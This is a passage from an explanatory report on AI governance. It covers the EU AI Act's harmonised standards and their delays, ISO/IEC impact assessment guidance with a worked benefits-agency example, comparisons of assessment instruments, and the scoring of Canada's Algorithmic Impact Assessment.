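The vendor can use the scales to specify the levels it wants before building the program, and an assessor can use them afterwards to score the result, with the manual, a demonstration or the logs as evidence. The purchasing manager can then compare programs, since one at level 4 for users does more than one at level 1. But the standard does not specify how high a hiring program should score. The rejected applicant is not a user but presumably a member of the wider public, so a vendor can give recruiters excellent explanations while telling her almost nothing.

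### The European presumption of compliance

European law uses standards more systematically than American law. Since 1985, the EU has often written only "essential requirements" into its product laws and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. The AI Act follows this model. For instance, it requires high-risk systems to be accurate but doesn't specify how vendors should test their accuracy.

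After the European Commission requests a standard, it follows the drafting as an observer without a vote and assesses the finished text before citing it, according to its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. Once the standard is cited, a vendor that follows it is presumed to comply with the law, and an authority that doubts this must show where the product or the company falls short. The presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses. EN 18286, for example, supports Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system, but following it does not show that a program's training data meet Article 10.

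The presumption is particularly valuable for a hiring tool because the Act lets the provider assess the tool's conformity itself. A provider of certain biometric systems can do the same if it has applied harmonised standards, but otherwise needs an outside assessor.

Many companies had hoped that ISO/IEC 42001 would satisfy Article 17 of the EU AI Act. The European Commission ruled it unsuitable because the two texts differ on what "risk" means and what the management system is for. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which may well be uncertainty about the organisation's own objectives. CEN-CENELEC's European draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), defines risk through the probability and severity of harm, and excludes risks to the organisation itself. If a company uses an AI program to screen CVs, a lawsuit over the program is a risk in the first sense, while the harm to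 an applicant who loses a job she should have got is a risk in the second. ISO/IEC 42001 does cover that harm through its impact assessment, but its system as a whole has a wider scope and focuses less on the people affected.

JTC 21 therefore wrote EN 18286 itself. It covers governance, control of the product over its life cycle, and documentation. A vendor that already holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can probably reuse many of its records, but must add what Article 17 requires, such as a procedure for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. EN 18286 is a standard about procedures, so the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that it "changes everything" seems exaggerated.

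Most of the other standards are still missing:

| Subject | Standard | Article of the AI Act | State in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | 17 | Cited on 14 October |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 | Draft; German comment period ended on 11 November |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | 10 | In development |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | 10 | In development |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, in three parts | 12, 13 and 14 | In development |
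| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | 43 | In development |

For general-purpose models, the Commission has not even requested standards and points developers to a code of practice, which carries no presumption of compliance.

### Late standards and the 2026 amendment

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, and wanted them by April 2025. According to the European Parliament's briefing, CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The quality of the drafts contributed to the delay. About a dozen Commission officials reviewed them all in February 2025 and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the documents fitted together. JTC 21 had also declined to develop the standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and the IEC, because it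 thought European conditions were too specific. That decision may have been right, but it gave the committee more to write.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the emergency measures the two bodies took in October 2025. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A draft that did well at the public enquiry could skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with the comments in the next version. This saves months, but if a trade union raises a good objection, the flawed version may be published before the committee addresses it.

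The standards were meant to be ready by the last quarter of 2026, but most duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI to postpone these duties. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original start date.

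Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* calls the delay in harmonised standards the primary reason for postponing the AI Act's deadlines. In the amendment's preamble, the European Union adds that guidance was late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Because harmonised standards are voluntary, a vendor could have complied without them, but it would have had to guess what an authority would accept and might have had to redo the work a year later. The preamble therefore refers to higher costs and does not claim that compliance was impossible.

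The Commission first proposed that the duties start once the standards and other support were available, or on the new dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council instead fixed the start dates at December 2027 and August 2028. Companies can plan around fixed dates, but the duties will now begin even if the standards are late again.

The sixteen-month postponement also enlarges the group of products that may never have to meet the requirements. A high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the European Union has clarified that further units of the same model share the exemption. If the vendor launches its CV program in November 2027, it can keep selling that version to supermarkets indefinitely. However, software changes so often that many products will lose the exemption, and systems intended for public authorities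 must comply by August 2030.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment from the opposite side. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict and that the amendment only gives the EU more time. The second point is hard to dispute.

### Who decides what is acceptable

The draft on risk management is a good test of Schiff's objection that technical bodies, some of them captured by industry, end up settling questions of value. The AI Act requires the risk that remains after all precautions to be acceptable, but leaves it to the committee to define what is acceptable. CEN-CENELEC's draft specifies no acceptable levels and instead requires the provider to establish objective criteria. The vendor of the CV program would therefore decide whether it is acceptable to shortlist parents with career breaks 10 per cent less often than equally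 qualified applicants.

One defence of this choice is that the draft applies to every kind of high-risk system, and no single figure could suit both a CV program and a surgical robot. The draft's annex on fundamental rights includes a section on setting criteria for interferences with those rights, but the annex is informative, so providers don't have to follow it.

The membership of JTC 21 is also disputed. In its January 2025 report *Bias Baked In*, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that about 55 per cent of members came from companies or consultancies. It then complained to the Ombudsman that big technology companies prevail and that the public can't see who the members are or read their minutes. The European Commission answered with a survey from within JTC 21, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.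 Both figures could be true if some consultants described themselves as independent. Outsiders can't check, because the experts' affiliations are not public and the committee's code of conduct bars participants from revealing them without consent.

The Commission also argues that the work needs industry expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. This is a good reason for companies to take part, but a weaker one for them to hold a majority. The evidence that other groups have real influence is better. The small firms' organisation chairs the working group on risk and quality management, and the consumer body ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

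The main safeguard is a review in which the Commission checks each standard before citing it and a member state or the European Parliament can object afterwards. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and called this review meaningful, but urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. The review works well when a standard contradicts the law, but it is less useful when the law does not specify a requirement, such as the size of an acceptable gap, because the reviewers then have nothing to compare the text with. The Commission says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements.

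Standards would still be subject to politics if a government agency wrote them. In July 2025 the Trump administration used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework. A committee is slower and more opaque, but a new president can't order changes to its text in the same way.

### Paying to read the standard

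ISO (2025) charges CHF 181 for ISO/IEC 42005, a 39-page document meant to support transparency. A vendor will hardly notice the expense, but it matters to a rejected applicant, a local journalist or a small charity that wants to know what a company has done when it claims to follow the standard. These readers may also need to consult other standards, since several may refer to one another. Drafts cost money too. DIN (2026) priced the German edition of the EN 18286 draft from €149.80, and DIN (2026) asks at least €173.40 for the draft on risk management. Registered users can read drafts free on DIN's portal during the comment period.

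The standards bodies reply that sales pay for the secretariats and meetings that produce the texts. If they gave the texts away, they would need more public money or higher fees from members, and higher fees would favour the large companies that critics already worry about. That is a fair point, but other arrangements exist. American taxpayers pay for NIST's framework, and since 2023 IEEE has offered its 7000 and 7001 standards free through a programme for AI ethics standards.

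Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission in 2018 for access to four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on testing for nickel. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment on 5 March 2024. It had held in 2016, in a case about building materials called *James Elliott Construction*, that harmonised standards form part of EU law. Because people must be able to read the law that applies to them, the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosure. It did not decide whether copyright can protect standards.

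The European Commission accepts that the ruling requires it to disclose harmonised standards, but only once the Official Journal has cited them. EN 18286 has qualified since October 2026. The draft standard on risk management does not qualify, and neither do the minutes and experts' contributions behind it, so the public has no right to read the text until it is too late to change it. The ruling does not cover ISO/IEC 42001 and 42005, because no EU law gives them legal effect. The supermarket chain may insist on both in its contract with the vendor, but an applicant will still have to pay to find out what they require.

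## How an ethical and social impact assessment is carried out

To carry out the impact assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, an organisation can follow the guidance in ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025). Its clauses are worded with "should" rather than "shall", so an organisation can't fail an audit against them.

Suppose a city's benefits agency wants to buy software that ranks housing benefit claims by how likely they are to contain an error. Investigators would check every claim that scores above a cut-off, and staff would pay the rest the same day. Each check takes three weeks, during which the claimant receives nothing.

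### Timing and scope

The agency uses dozens of programs and can't study them all in depth, so it starts with triage. The final draft that ISO/IEC circulated in January 2025 suggests using a short version of the assessment to find out which systems need the full one. An organisation that assesses only "high-risk" systems should write down what it means by that. The agency might ask whether each program affects who gets money, how much or when. By that test, the claims software needs a full assessment and the spam filter doesn't.

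The best time to assess is before the agency signs the contract, when it can still reject the software, but at that point it knows little about it. A sensible agency therefore does a first assessment before choosing a vendor and a fuller one before launch. The draft also lists changes after launch that should prompt a reassessment, including new users, new data, a drop in performance, a change in the law and a move to another location. The reassessment should come before the change takes effect, so an agency that wants to use the software for disability benefits too has to reassess it first.

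Next the agency defines the scope of the assessment, which is easy to make too narrow. The ranking model only produces numbers. The harm comes from the cut-off, the three-week check and the rule that stops payment during the check, so an assessment limited to the model would miss most of it. ISO/IEC 42005 allows an organisation to assess either a whole system or one component, and the agency should assess the whole system.

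It also names the people responsible for doing the work, finding the documents, consulting others and approving the result. The draft mentions that labour representatives can contribute. The agency would be unwise to put the manager with the savings target in charge.

### Uses, misuses and the people affected

The assessors then describe the software, its data and the place where the agency will use it, including the languages people speak there. They record the intended use, which here is deciding which claims to check. They also look for what ISO/IEC 42005 calls reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the developer did not intend but that can result from predictable behaviour by the intended users. For example, investigators may treat a high score as proof of fraud and reject a claim on weak evidence, or a manager may rank neighbourhoods by their average score.

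Under ISO's standard, an organisation should set thresholds in advance for "sensitive" and "restricted" uses, and document what happens when a project crosses one, such as referring the decision to more senior people. A sensitive use is one that can have a significant adverse impact on people, as this whole project can. A restricted use is one that a law, policy or contract limits. For example, the agency could forbid other departments from seeing the scores.

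The list of interested parties can be very long, since it includes anyone who can affect the decision, is affected by it or believes they are. Claimants and investigators are directly affected, but the list may also include the children in a claimant's household, landlords waiting for rent and charities that help people with the forms.

Talking to these people can reveal things the data do not show. An adviser at a charity might explain that seasonal workers must report every change in their earnings, and that each report is another chance to make a mistake. The agency would then know to look at seasonal workers when it tests the software.

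### Harms and benefits

An annex to ISO/IEC 42005 classifies harms and benefits, and BSI's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025) lists fairness, reliability, safety and privacy among its factors. The assessors estimate how large and how likely each effect is.

The agency rechecks 10,000 past claims by hand, because its old records contain only the errors that investigators happened to look for. It finds errors in 600 claims. It then runs the software on the same 10,000 claims, and the software flags 1,000 of them, 300 with errors and 700 without.

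| Claims without an error | Number | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| From people with irregular earnings | 4,050 | 486 (12 per cent) |
| From everyone else | 5,350 | 214 (4 per cent) |

People with irregular earnings make up 43 per cent of the claimants who did nothing wrong but 69 per cent of those who would have to wait three weeks. The benefits go into the file as well. If every claim currently takes ten days, 9,000 claimants would get their money sooner.

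The agency might also want to compare ethnic groups or people with and without disabilities, but European law restricts the use of the sensitive data this requires. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) now lets deployers process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, which previously only providers of high-risk systems could do. Its preamble gives the example of biased eligibility and risk-scoring tools that keep certain groups from public services.

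Organisations choose their own scales for rating impacts. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note for EU-funded researchers that is not official guidance on the AI Act, offers one option. Its method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores or averaging across rights, according to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026). This suits the agency's case well because, if the software seriously threatens the right to social assistance but hardly affects privacy or free expression, an average would understate that threat.

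### Mitigation, approval and review

The agency has several ways to reduce the harm. The vendor could retrain the model without using the number of reported income changes as an input. Suppose the retrained model wrongly flags 6 per cent of the claimants with irregular earnings and 5 per cent of the others, but finds 260 errors instead of 300. The agency could also pay people provisionally while it checks their claims. This would remove most of the harm from a wrong flag, but the agency would never recover some of the money.

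Someone has to decide whether these measures are worth the cost. ISO/IEC 42005 calls for an approval process that specifies who signs off and when the organisation needs outside validation. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it sets no limit on acceptable harm, so a director could approve the original software, with its gap of 12 to 4, and still follow the guidance.

The agency keeps a record of the test results, the measures it rejected and who approved the project. It reports to its own management and, where appropriate, to outsiders, while protecting sensitive information. For example, it could reasonably publish the error rates but keep the cut-off secret.

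After launch, it monitors the wrongly flagged claims in each group every month. It should also check a random sample of claims that the software did not flag. Otherwise it won't learn which errors the software misses, and the software will still miss them after it is retrained.

### What the agency needs from the vendor

The agency can test the software on its own claims, but only the vendor knows what data it trained the model on and where the model failed in earlier tests. The vendor may have done its own assessment, particularly if it holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. One annex of ISO/IEC 42005 matches its steps to the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, and another explains how to use the results in ordinary risk management.

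The AI Act similarly requires the provider of a high-risk system to give deployers instructions that cover the system's accuracy, known risks and human oversight. The deployer must then take this information into account in its own assessment. If the vendor compared only men and women in its tests, the agency receives truthful instructions that contain no information about seasonal workers.

A deployer may also rely on an assessment by the provider "in similar cases". This saves work, but the provider may have done its study in a city where nearly everyone has a steady wage, so the findings may not apply to people with irregular incomes. An agency that wants better information should ask for it before signing the contract.

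### The six elements of Article 27

The agency is a public body and benefits decisions are on the AI Act's high-risk list, so it will have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The European Commission's text of Article 27 lists six elements:

| Element | What the agency might write |
|---|---|
| (a) The processes in which the deployer will use the system | Investigators check housing benefit claims above the cut-off, and staff pay the rest |
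| (b) The period and frequency of use | Every working day for three years |
| (c) The people and groups likely to be affected | Claimants, especially those with irregular earnings, and their children |
| (d) The specific risks of harm to them, given the provider's information | Honest claimants wait three weeks and fall behind with the rent |
| (e) Human oversight, following the provider's instructions | An investigator decides every flagged claim and can overrule the software |
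| (f) Measures if the risks materialise, including governance and complaints | A manager can suspend the ranking, and an officer outside the fraud team handles complaints |

The list does not include the software's benefits or whether the agency needs it. Element (f) covers what happens after something has gone wrong. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) wanted the Commission to make clear that the assessment's main purpose is to prevent violations. It also asked that assessors have expertise in fundamental rights or get help from someone who does.

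The duty to carry out an assessment applies to the first use of a system. After that, the deployer must update the assessment if it considers that any of the elements assessed has changed, so the organisation that would have to do the update also decides whether it is needed. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, criticises the duty's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards.

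The duty applies from 2 December 2027, and the official template is still a draft. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) set out elements for a model template. The Commission's AI Office published its draft on 16 November 2026, with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the public can comment until 15 January 2027, and some deployers will test the draft on their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers will have to complete it and submit it to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

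The agency will also need a data protection impact assessment. The 2026 amendment (on EUR-Lex) lets deployers refer to relevant parts of the data protection assessment in the fundamental rights assessment, or copy them into it. This avoids some duplication, but the combined paperwork can still be heavy. The DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a Catalan form that covers both assessments, is 64 pages long.

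### Four instruments compared

UNESCO published its Ethical Impact Assessment in 2023 to help governments apply its Recommendation on AI ethics. It is mainly for public bodies that buy AI systems. Assessors first consider whether the project needs AI at all, then go through the Recommendation's principles one at a time.

HUDERIA is the Council of Europe's method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. Its AI committee adopted the method in November 2024 to support the Council's treaty on AI. The method has four parts: an analysis of the context, which also shows how much further work the system needs; a process for engaging the people affected; an assessment of the risks and impacts; and a mitigation plan. Assessors judge an impact by how serious it is, how many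 people it affects, whether it is reversible and how likely it is.

| | UNESCO's assessment | HUDERIA | Fundamental rights impact assessment | Data protection impact assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must do it | Nobody, unless a government requires it | Nobody, unless a government requires it | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain lenders and insurers | Any organisation whose handling of personal data is likely to put people at high risk |
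| What it covers | The need for AI, then effects under each UNESCO principle, including the environment | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Fundamental rights in the deployer's own use | The need for the data processing, and its risks to people's rights |
| Who is consulted | People affected and experts from several fields | People affected, through a separate process | Nobody is compulsory | The data protection officer, if there is one, and "where appropriate" the people affected |
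| What is published | The assessment, "where appropriate" | No fixed requirement | A summary in an EU database, for public bodies only | No general duty, but public bodies that use high-risk AI add a summary to the same database |
| Can it stop a project? | Only if the organisation decides to stop | Only if the organisation decides to stop | The deployer notifies an authority but needs no approval | Yes, a regulator can ban the processing |

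The two voluntary methods go further on consultation than the AI Act, which does not require an agency to consult anyone. The Act leaves the matter to its preamble, where the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 96* states that deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders", such as representatives of the people affected.

Of the four assessments, only the data protection assessment has a built-in procedure that can lead to a ban. If the agency finds that a high risk remains after all its precautions, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. The authority normally has eight weeks to reply, or fourteen in complex cases, and can prohibit the processing. However, the agency rates the remaining risk itself, and it does not have to consult the authority if it rates that risk as medium.

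The impact assessment required by Article 27 of the AI Act has weaker enforcement than deployers' general duties under Article 26. The Act as adopted in 2024 sets fines for deployers that breach Article 26 but lists none for Article 27, so the penalty for skipping the assessment will depend on national law.

### A classroom test from 2023

An assessment might be worth doing even without a regulator if it makes people notice harms they would otherwise have missed. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) tested whether it does. Their participants, in March 2023, were 38 students in a university course on AI and society, all of whom knew some machine learning.

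Johnson and Heidari divided the students at random into teams of three or four. In each team, students played a machine learning scientist, a product manager and at least one representative of the users. Half the teams imagined that their company was building a general-purpose video chatbot, and the other half imagined that it was building one to interview job applicants. Each team then worked through one of three impact assessment forms, from the US government's Chief Information Officers Council, the Canadian government or Microsoft. The students answered a questionnaire before and after the exercise, all within one 80-minute online class.

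Half of the participants changed their minds about which value was most urgent for their product. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale, and the responsibility they assigned to machine learning experts rose from 4.24 to 4.50. Some also moved from naming problems to suggesting remedies, such as an audit trail.

The students tended to notice the issues their form covered. Five of those with Microsoft's form named stereotyping as a top concern afterwards, and nobody with another form did. Only the American form had a question about children, and several students who used it mentioned children.

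They also had plenty of complaints. Many found the questions vague or lacked the information to answer them. Some could not tell how the Canadian form calculated its score. Teams assessing the general-purpose chatbot struggled most, because the forms were written for assessors who knew what the product was for.

This evidence is weak. Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests, and they warn that students lack the experience of real practitioners. No group discussed the chatbot without a form, so the discussion alone may account for some of the change. The students also had no product to sell, and a team that has spent a year on one may be much less willing to find fault with it.

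### What counts as an impact

The questions' influence on the students fits an argument that Metcalf, Moss and colleagues made two years earlier in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021). They distinguish harms, which people experience, from impacts, which are the measurable proxies that institutions agree to count. They argue that people with power over the assessment process construct impacts rather than simply discover them, and thereby decide who is accountable for what.

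The benefits agency could choose among several impacts to measure, and its choice affects who has to answer for the harm to a family, even though the harm is the same. If it counts wrongly flagged cases, the vendor has to explain its model. If it counts days without money, the agency has to explain why checking a case takes three weeks. If it counts evictions, the city council may have to defend the rule that stops payment during a check.

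Metcalf and colleagues want the people who are harmed to help decide what counts as an impact. They argue that an organisation that defines its own impacts and reviews its own results is accountable to nobody, so they also want an outside body with the authority to demand answers.

One reply is that the law can supply the list of what to assess. A deployer under Article 27 of the AI Act has to consider fundamental rights, and ENNHRI wants the benchmarks to come from human rights standards. This limits the agency's discretion, but someone must still translate "the right to social assistance" into a number of days. The list may also be too short. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, count 23 rights that the AI Act identifies and argue that AI can affect others as well.

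Letting affected people define the impacts also has practical drawbacks. If every city works out its own list with local residents, nobody can compare the results, and the residents have to give up their time. *Proposing PaFRIA* (Ullstein, Hohendanner and colleagues) offers a participatory process designed to fit Article 27, so each agency would not have to invent one. But the agency would still choose whom to invite. A fixed core of measures with room for local additions seems a reasonable compromise, and Metcalf and colleagues' argument does not rule it out.

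### How organisations adapt assessments to their routines

Andrew Selbst, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, gives impact assessments two aims in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021): to make developers think about social harm early enough to change the product, and to create a record that regulators and the public can learn from.

Lawmakers have to leave much of the detail to firms, because firms know the technology best. But firms interpret a vague duty through their existing routines, which are designed to make money and avoid lawsuits. Even without bad faith, the legal department turns the assessment into a form, the engineers learn which answers get a quick approval, and a consultant sells software to fill it in.

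Selbst draws on research into American employment law by the sociologist Lauren Edelman. Employers responded to the ban on discrimination by setting up policies and complaint offices, and judges came to accept these as signs of compliance, often without asking whether they worked. In such symbolic compliance, the required documents exist but the conduct they should govern has not changed. One of Johnson and Heidari's students noticed that the Canadian form could allow this, because many questions about mitigation asked only whether a procedure existed, and any in-house procedure would satisfy them.

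Selbst nevertheless supports impact assessments and offers the main reply himself, which is that the second aim may be achieved even if firms weaken the first. Even a dull form records what a developer tested and knew, and regulators can use a few hundred of these records to write better rules. Preparing them may also gradually change what engineers consider normal practice.

That reply works only if someone outside the firm can read the records. Article 27 meets this condition fairly well, since the authority receives the completed template. ISO/IEC 42005 meets it less well, because the organisation decides which outsiders see the assessment.

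A benefits agency has no shareholders, but it may have promised the council savings from fraud detection. That promise can distort its assessment as much as a sales target can distort a firm's.

### The ski resort and the mule deer

In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that the National Environmental Policy Act does not stop a federal agency from going ahead with a project after properly assessing it and finding serious environmental harm.

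A developer wanted to build a ski resort in a national forest in Washington State. The US Forest Service studied the effects, including those on a large herd of mule deer, and decided to grant a permit. It estimated the likely loss at up to 15 per cent of the herd, while the state's game department feared a loss of 50 per cent. Local groups sued, and a federal appeals court held that the Forest Service needed a complete plan to mitigate the harm.

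The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that the National Environmental Policy Act prescribes a process and does not mandate particular results. An agency must examine the environmental effects carefully, discuss possible mitigation in reasonable detail and let the public see the study. It may then decide that other values outweigh the damage. The justices added that the permit would have been lawful even if the resort had wiped out the entire herd.

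The Court went further in May 2025, in a case about a railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. It held that the responsible agency did not have to study the oil drilling and refining that the railway would encourage, and told judges to defer to agencies on such questions. The ruling illustrates Metcalf and colleagues' point, since the agency does not have to account for effects that it may leave out of its study.

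An AI law on the same model would let the benefits agency use the ranking software with the original gap of 12 to 4, as long as it had studied and documented the gap. Article 27 is similar, because none of its six elements sets a limit on harm. American federal agencies have faced a slightly stricter rule since April 2025, when the White House budget office told them to stop using any "high-impact" AI that falls short of certain minimum practices. But most of those practices are also procedural steps, such as testing and staff training, and an agency's own AI officer can waive them.

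Any limit on the result has to come from another law. European agencies must also obey laws on discrimination, data protection and human rights, and an honest assessment can give a claimant's lawyer evidence for a case under those laws. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a system the Dutch government used to look for benefit fraud by combining official records. The judges found that the legislation interfered too much with private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked.

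After an assessment, the people in charge can also decide to drop the project. Amsterdam built a program called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reconstructed its history in 2025. The city tested the program for bias and consulted a council of benefit recipients and their advocates, which opposed it. An early version wrongly flagged too many people with a migration background, so the developers corrected it. In a live trial in 2023, the corrected version wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often than others, and it was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The city then dropped the project.

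## Canada's scored impact assessment and what its published results show

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, the form that puzzled some of Johnson and Heidari's students, is an online questionnaire for federal departments that want to automate decisions. Unlike the ISO and EU assessments, it produces a score, which determines the safeguards the department must put in place.

Departments must complete the impact assessment under the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, an internal rule that binds much of the federal government but not private companies. The directive belongs to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the central agency that sets management rules for the civil service, and has applied to new systems since April 2020. It covers any technology that assists or replaces human judgment in an administrative decision, meaning one that affects a person's legal rights, privileges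 or interests. This can include a few hand-written rules as well as a neural network. A senior official, normally an assistant deputy minister, must publish the results before the department starts using the system.

### From answers to a level

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, last updated in May 2026, explains the scoring. There are 65 questions about risk, in six areas:

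| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, are about mitigation, such as consulting people, testing the data for bias and letting clients challenge a decision. The calculation then has four steps:

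1. Add up the risk points to get the raw score.
2. Add up the mitigation points.
3. If the mitigation points come to at least 80 per cent of 77, deduct 15 per cent from the raw score. Otherwise leave it alone.
4. Divide the result by 169. Up to 25 per cent is Level I, 26 to 50 is Level II, 51 to 75 is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

The government amended the directive in June 2025. The table shows the main duties in the April 2023 version, which applied to the published assessment examined below:

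| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | One outside expert, with published findings | As Level II | Two outside experts |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | As Level III |
| Explanation | A general one, published | An individual one for each refusal | As Level II | As Level II |
| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | A human makes the final decision | As Level III |
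| Approval | None | None | The department's deputy head | The Treasury Board |

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a proposal that preceded the amendment, would have extended the notice to Level I and required an assistant deputy minister to approve systems at Levels I and II. It kept the rule that a human must make the final decision only at Levels III and IV.

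The assessment allots more points to data than to impact. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and type of decision, but no points anywhere else, would score 60, or 36 per cent. That would put it at Level II, where a computer may decide alone. It would need about 70 more points from the other areas to reach Level IV, where the directive describes decisions as having irreversible and perpetual effects. This is an extreme example, because a system that harmful would nearly always score points for its data and technology too. But because the formula adds all the points together, a low data score can offset a serious effect on people. Mantelero's method avoids this by rating each right separately.

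### One point of mitigation

Suppose a Canadian department wants software like the benefits agency's, and its answers add up to 90 of 169 risk points. That is 53 per cent, which puts the software at Level III. The score falls by 15 per cent if the department earns at least 80 per cent of the 77 mitigation points, so it needs 62 points to get the deduction. Its score would then be 76.5, or 45 per cent, which is Level II. Under the 2023 duties, the department would no longer need a human to make the final decision or the deputy head to approve the system, and it could publish less documentation.

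The extra point can come from something as minor as preparing a concept case for the government's Enterprise Architecture Review Board, which earned departments a point in an older version of the questionnaire. Preparing one may be good practice, but it is hardly a substitute for having a person review the claim.

The deduction changes the level only when the raw score is a little above a boundary, at roughly 44 to 49, 87 to 99 or 129 to 149 points. A system with 160 points stays at Level IV even after the deduction.

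A high threshold makes some sense because if every measure earned a small deduction, departments could collect a few easy ones and drop a level, whereas reaching 80 per cent takes a lot of work. But the formula treats a department with 20 mitigation points the same as one with 61, and a department that already has 62 gains nothing from doing more. The formula is also partly circular. In the older version, departments earned two points for letting staff overrule the system, and those points could help them reach a level at which no human has to be involved. The Secretariat could avoid both problems by leaving mitigation out of the calculation, but departments would then have less reason to exceed their minimum duties.

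### Departments score themselves

The department that wants the system also answers the assessment questions about it. The Secretariat's staff help with interpretation and oversee compliance, and departments should be ready to provide evidence if asked. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains that outside experts review systems only at Level II and above. A department that underestimates its system's risks and rates it Level I therefore also avoids the review that might have caught the mistake.

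Departments can see their impact level before they commit to their answers. On its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* site, the Government of Canada invites them to use the tool as many times as they need. This helps teams plan, because they can find out how a design change would affect their duties, but it also lets them try different answers until they get a convenient level. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, since departments only have to publish the final results.

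The instruction on missing information is harder to defend. If the answer to a question is unknown, the department should "select the lowest score option". This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on risk questions, it gives a department a lower risk score for knowing less about its project. Suppose the true score is 90, but the team doesn't yet know whether its software will combine data from several sources or connect to other IT systems. In the older version, a yes to either question added four points. If each yes still does, the team would enter 82 points, or 49 per cent, and start the project at Level II.

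The Secretariat partly addresses this problem by having departments complete the assessment twice, at the start of the design phase and again before launch. By then, the team should know what its software connects to. However, the first result guides the consultation and mitigation work, so a team that starts at too low a level may plan too little of both. Some facts may also be unknown at launch, such as how well the system works for a small group of clients. If departments had to choose the highest-scoring option when they didn't know a fact, they would have a reason to find out.

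People with different expertise may also answer differently. According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, IT departments often oversaw the early assessments, and the quality of the assessments improved when legal and subject experts joined. The Secretariat now recommends a multidisciplinary team.

### A model that closes benefit recalculations

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the Machine Learning Workload project is an example of a completed form. The department used version 0.10.0 of the questionnaire, which is older than today's, so the current maximum scores of 169 and 77 don't apply. The form has grown, and an earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page listed only 51 risk and 34 mitigation questions.

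The project concerns Employment Insurance, which pays benefits to people who are out of work. When new information about a claim arrives, for instance from an employer, an officer has to recalculate the benefit. This happens about 300,000 times a year, but rose to more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department trained a model on past claims to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. It planned to close the cases with no predicted change so that officers could work on the rest.

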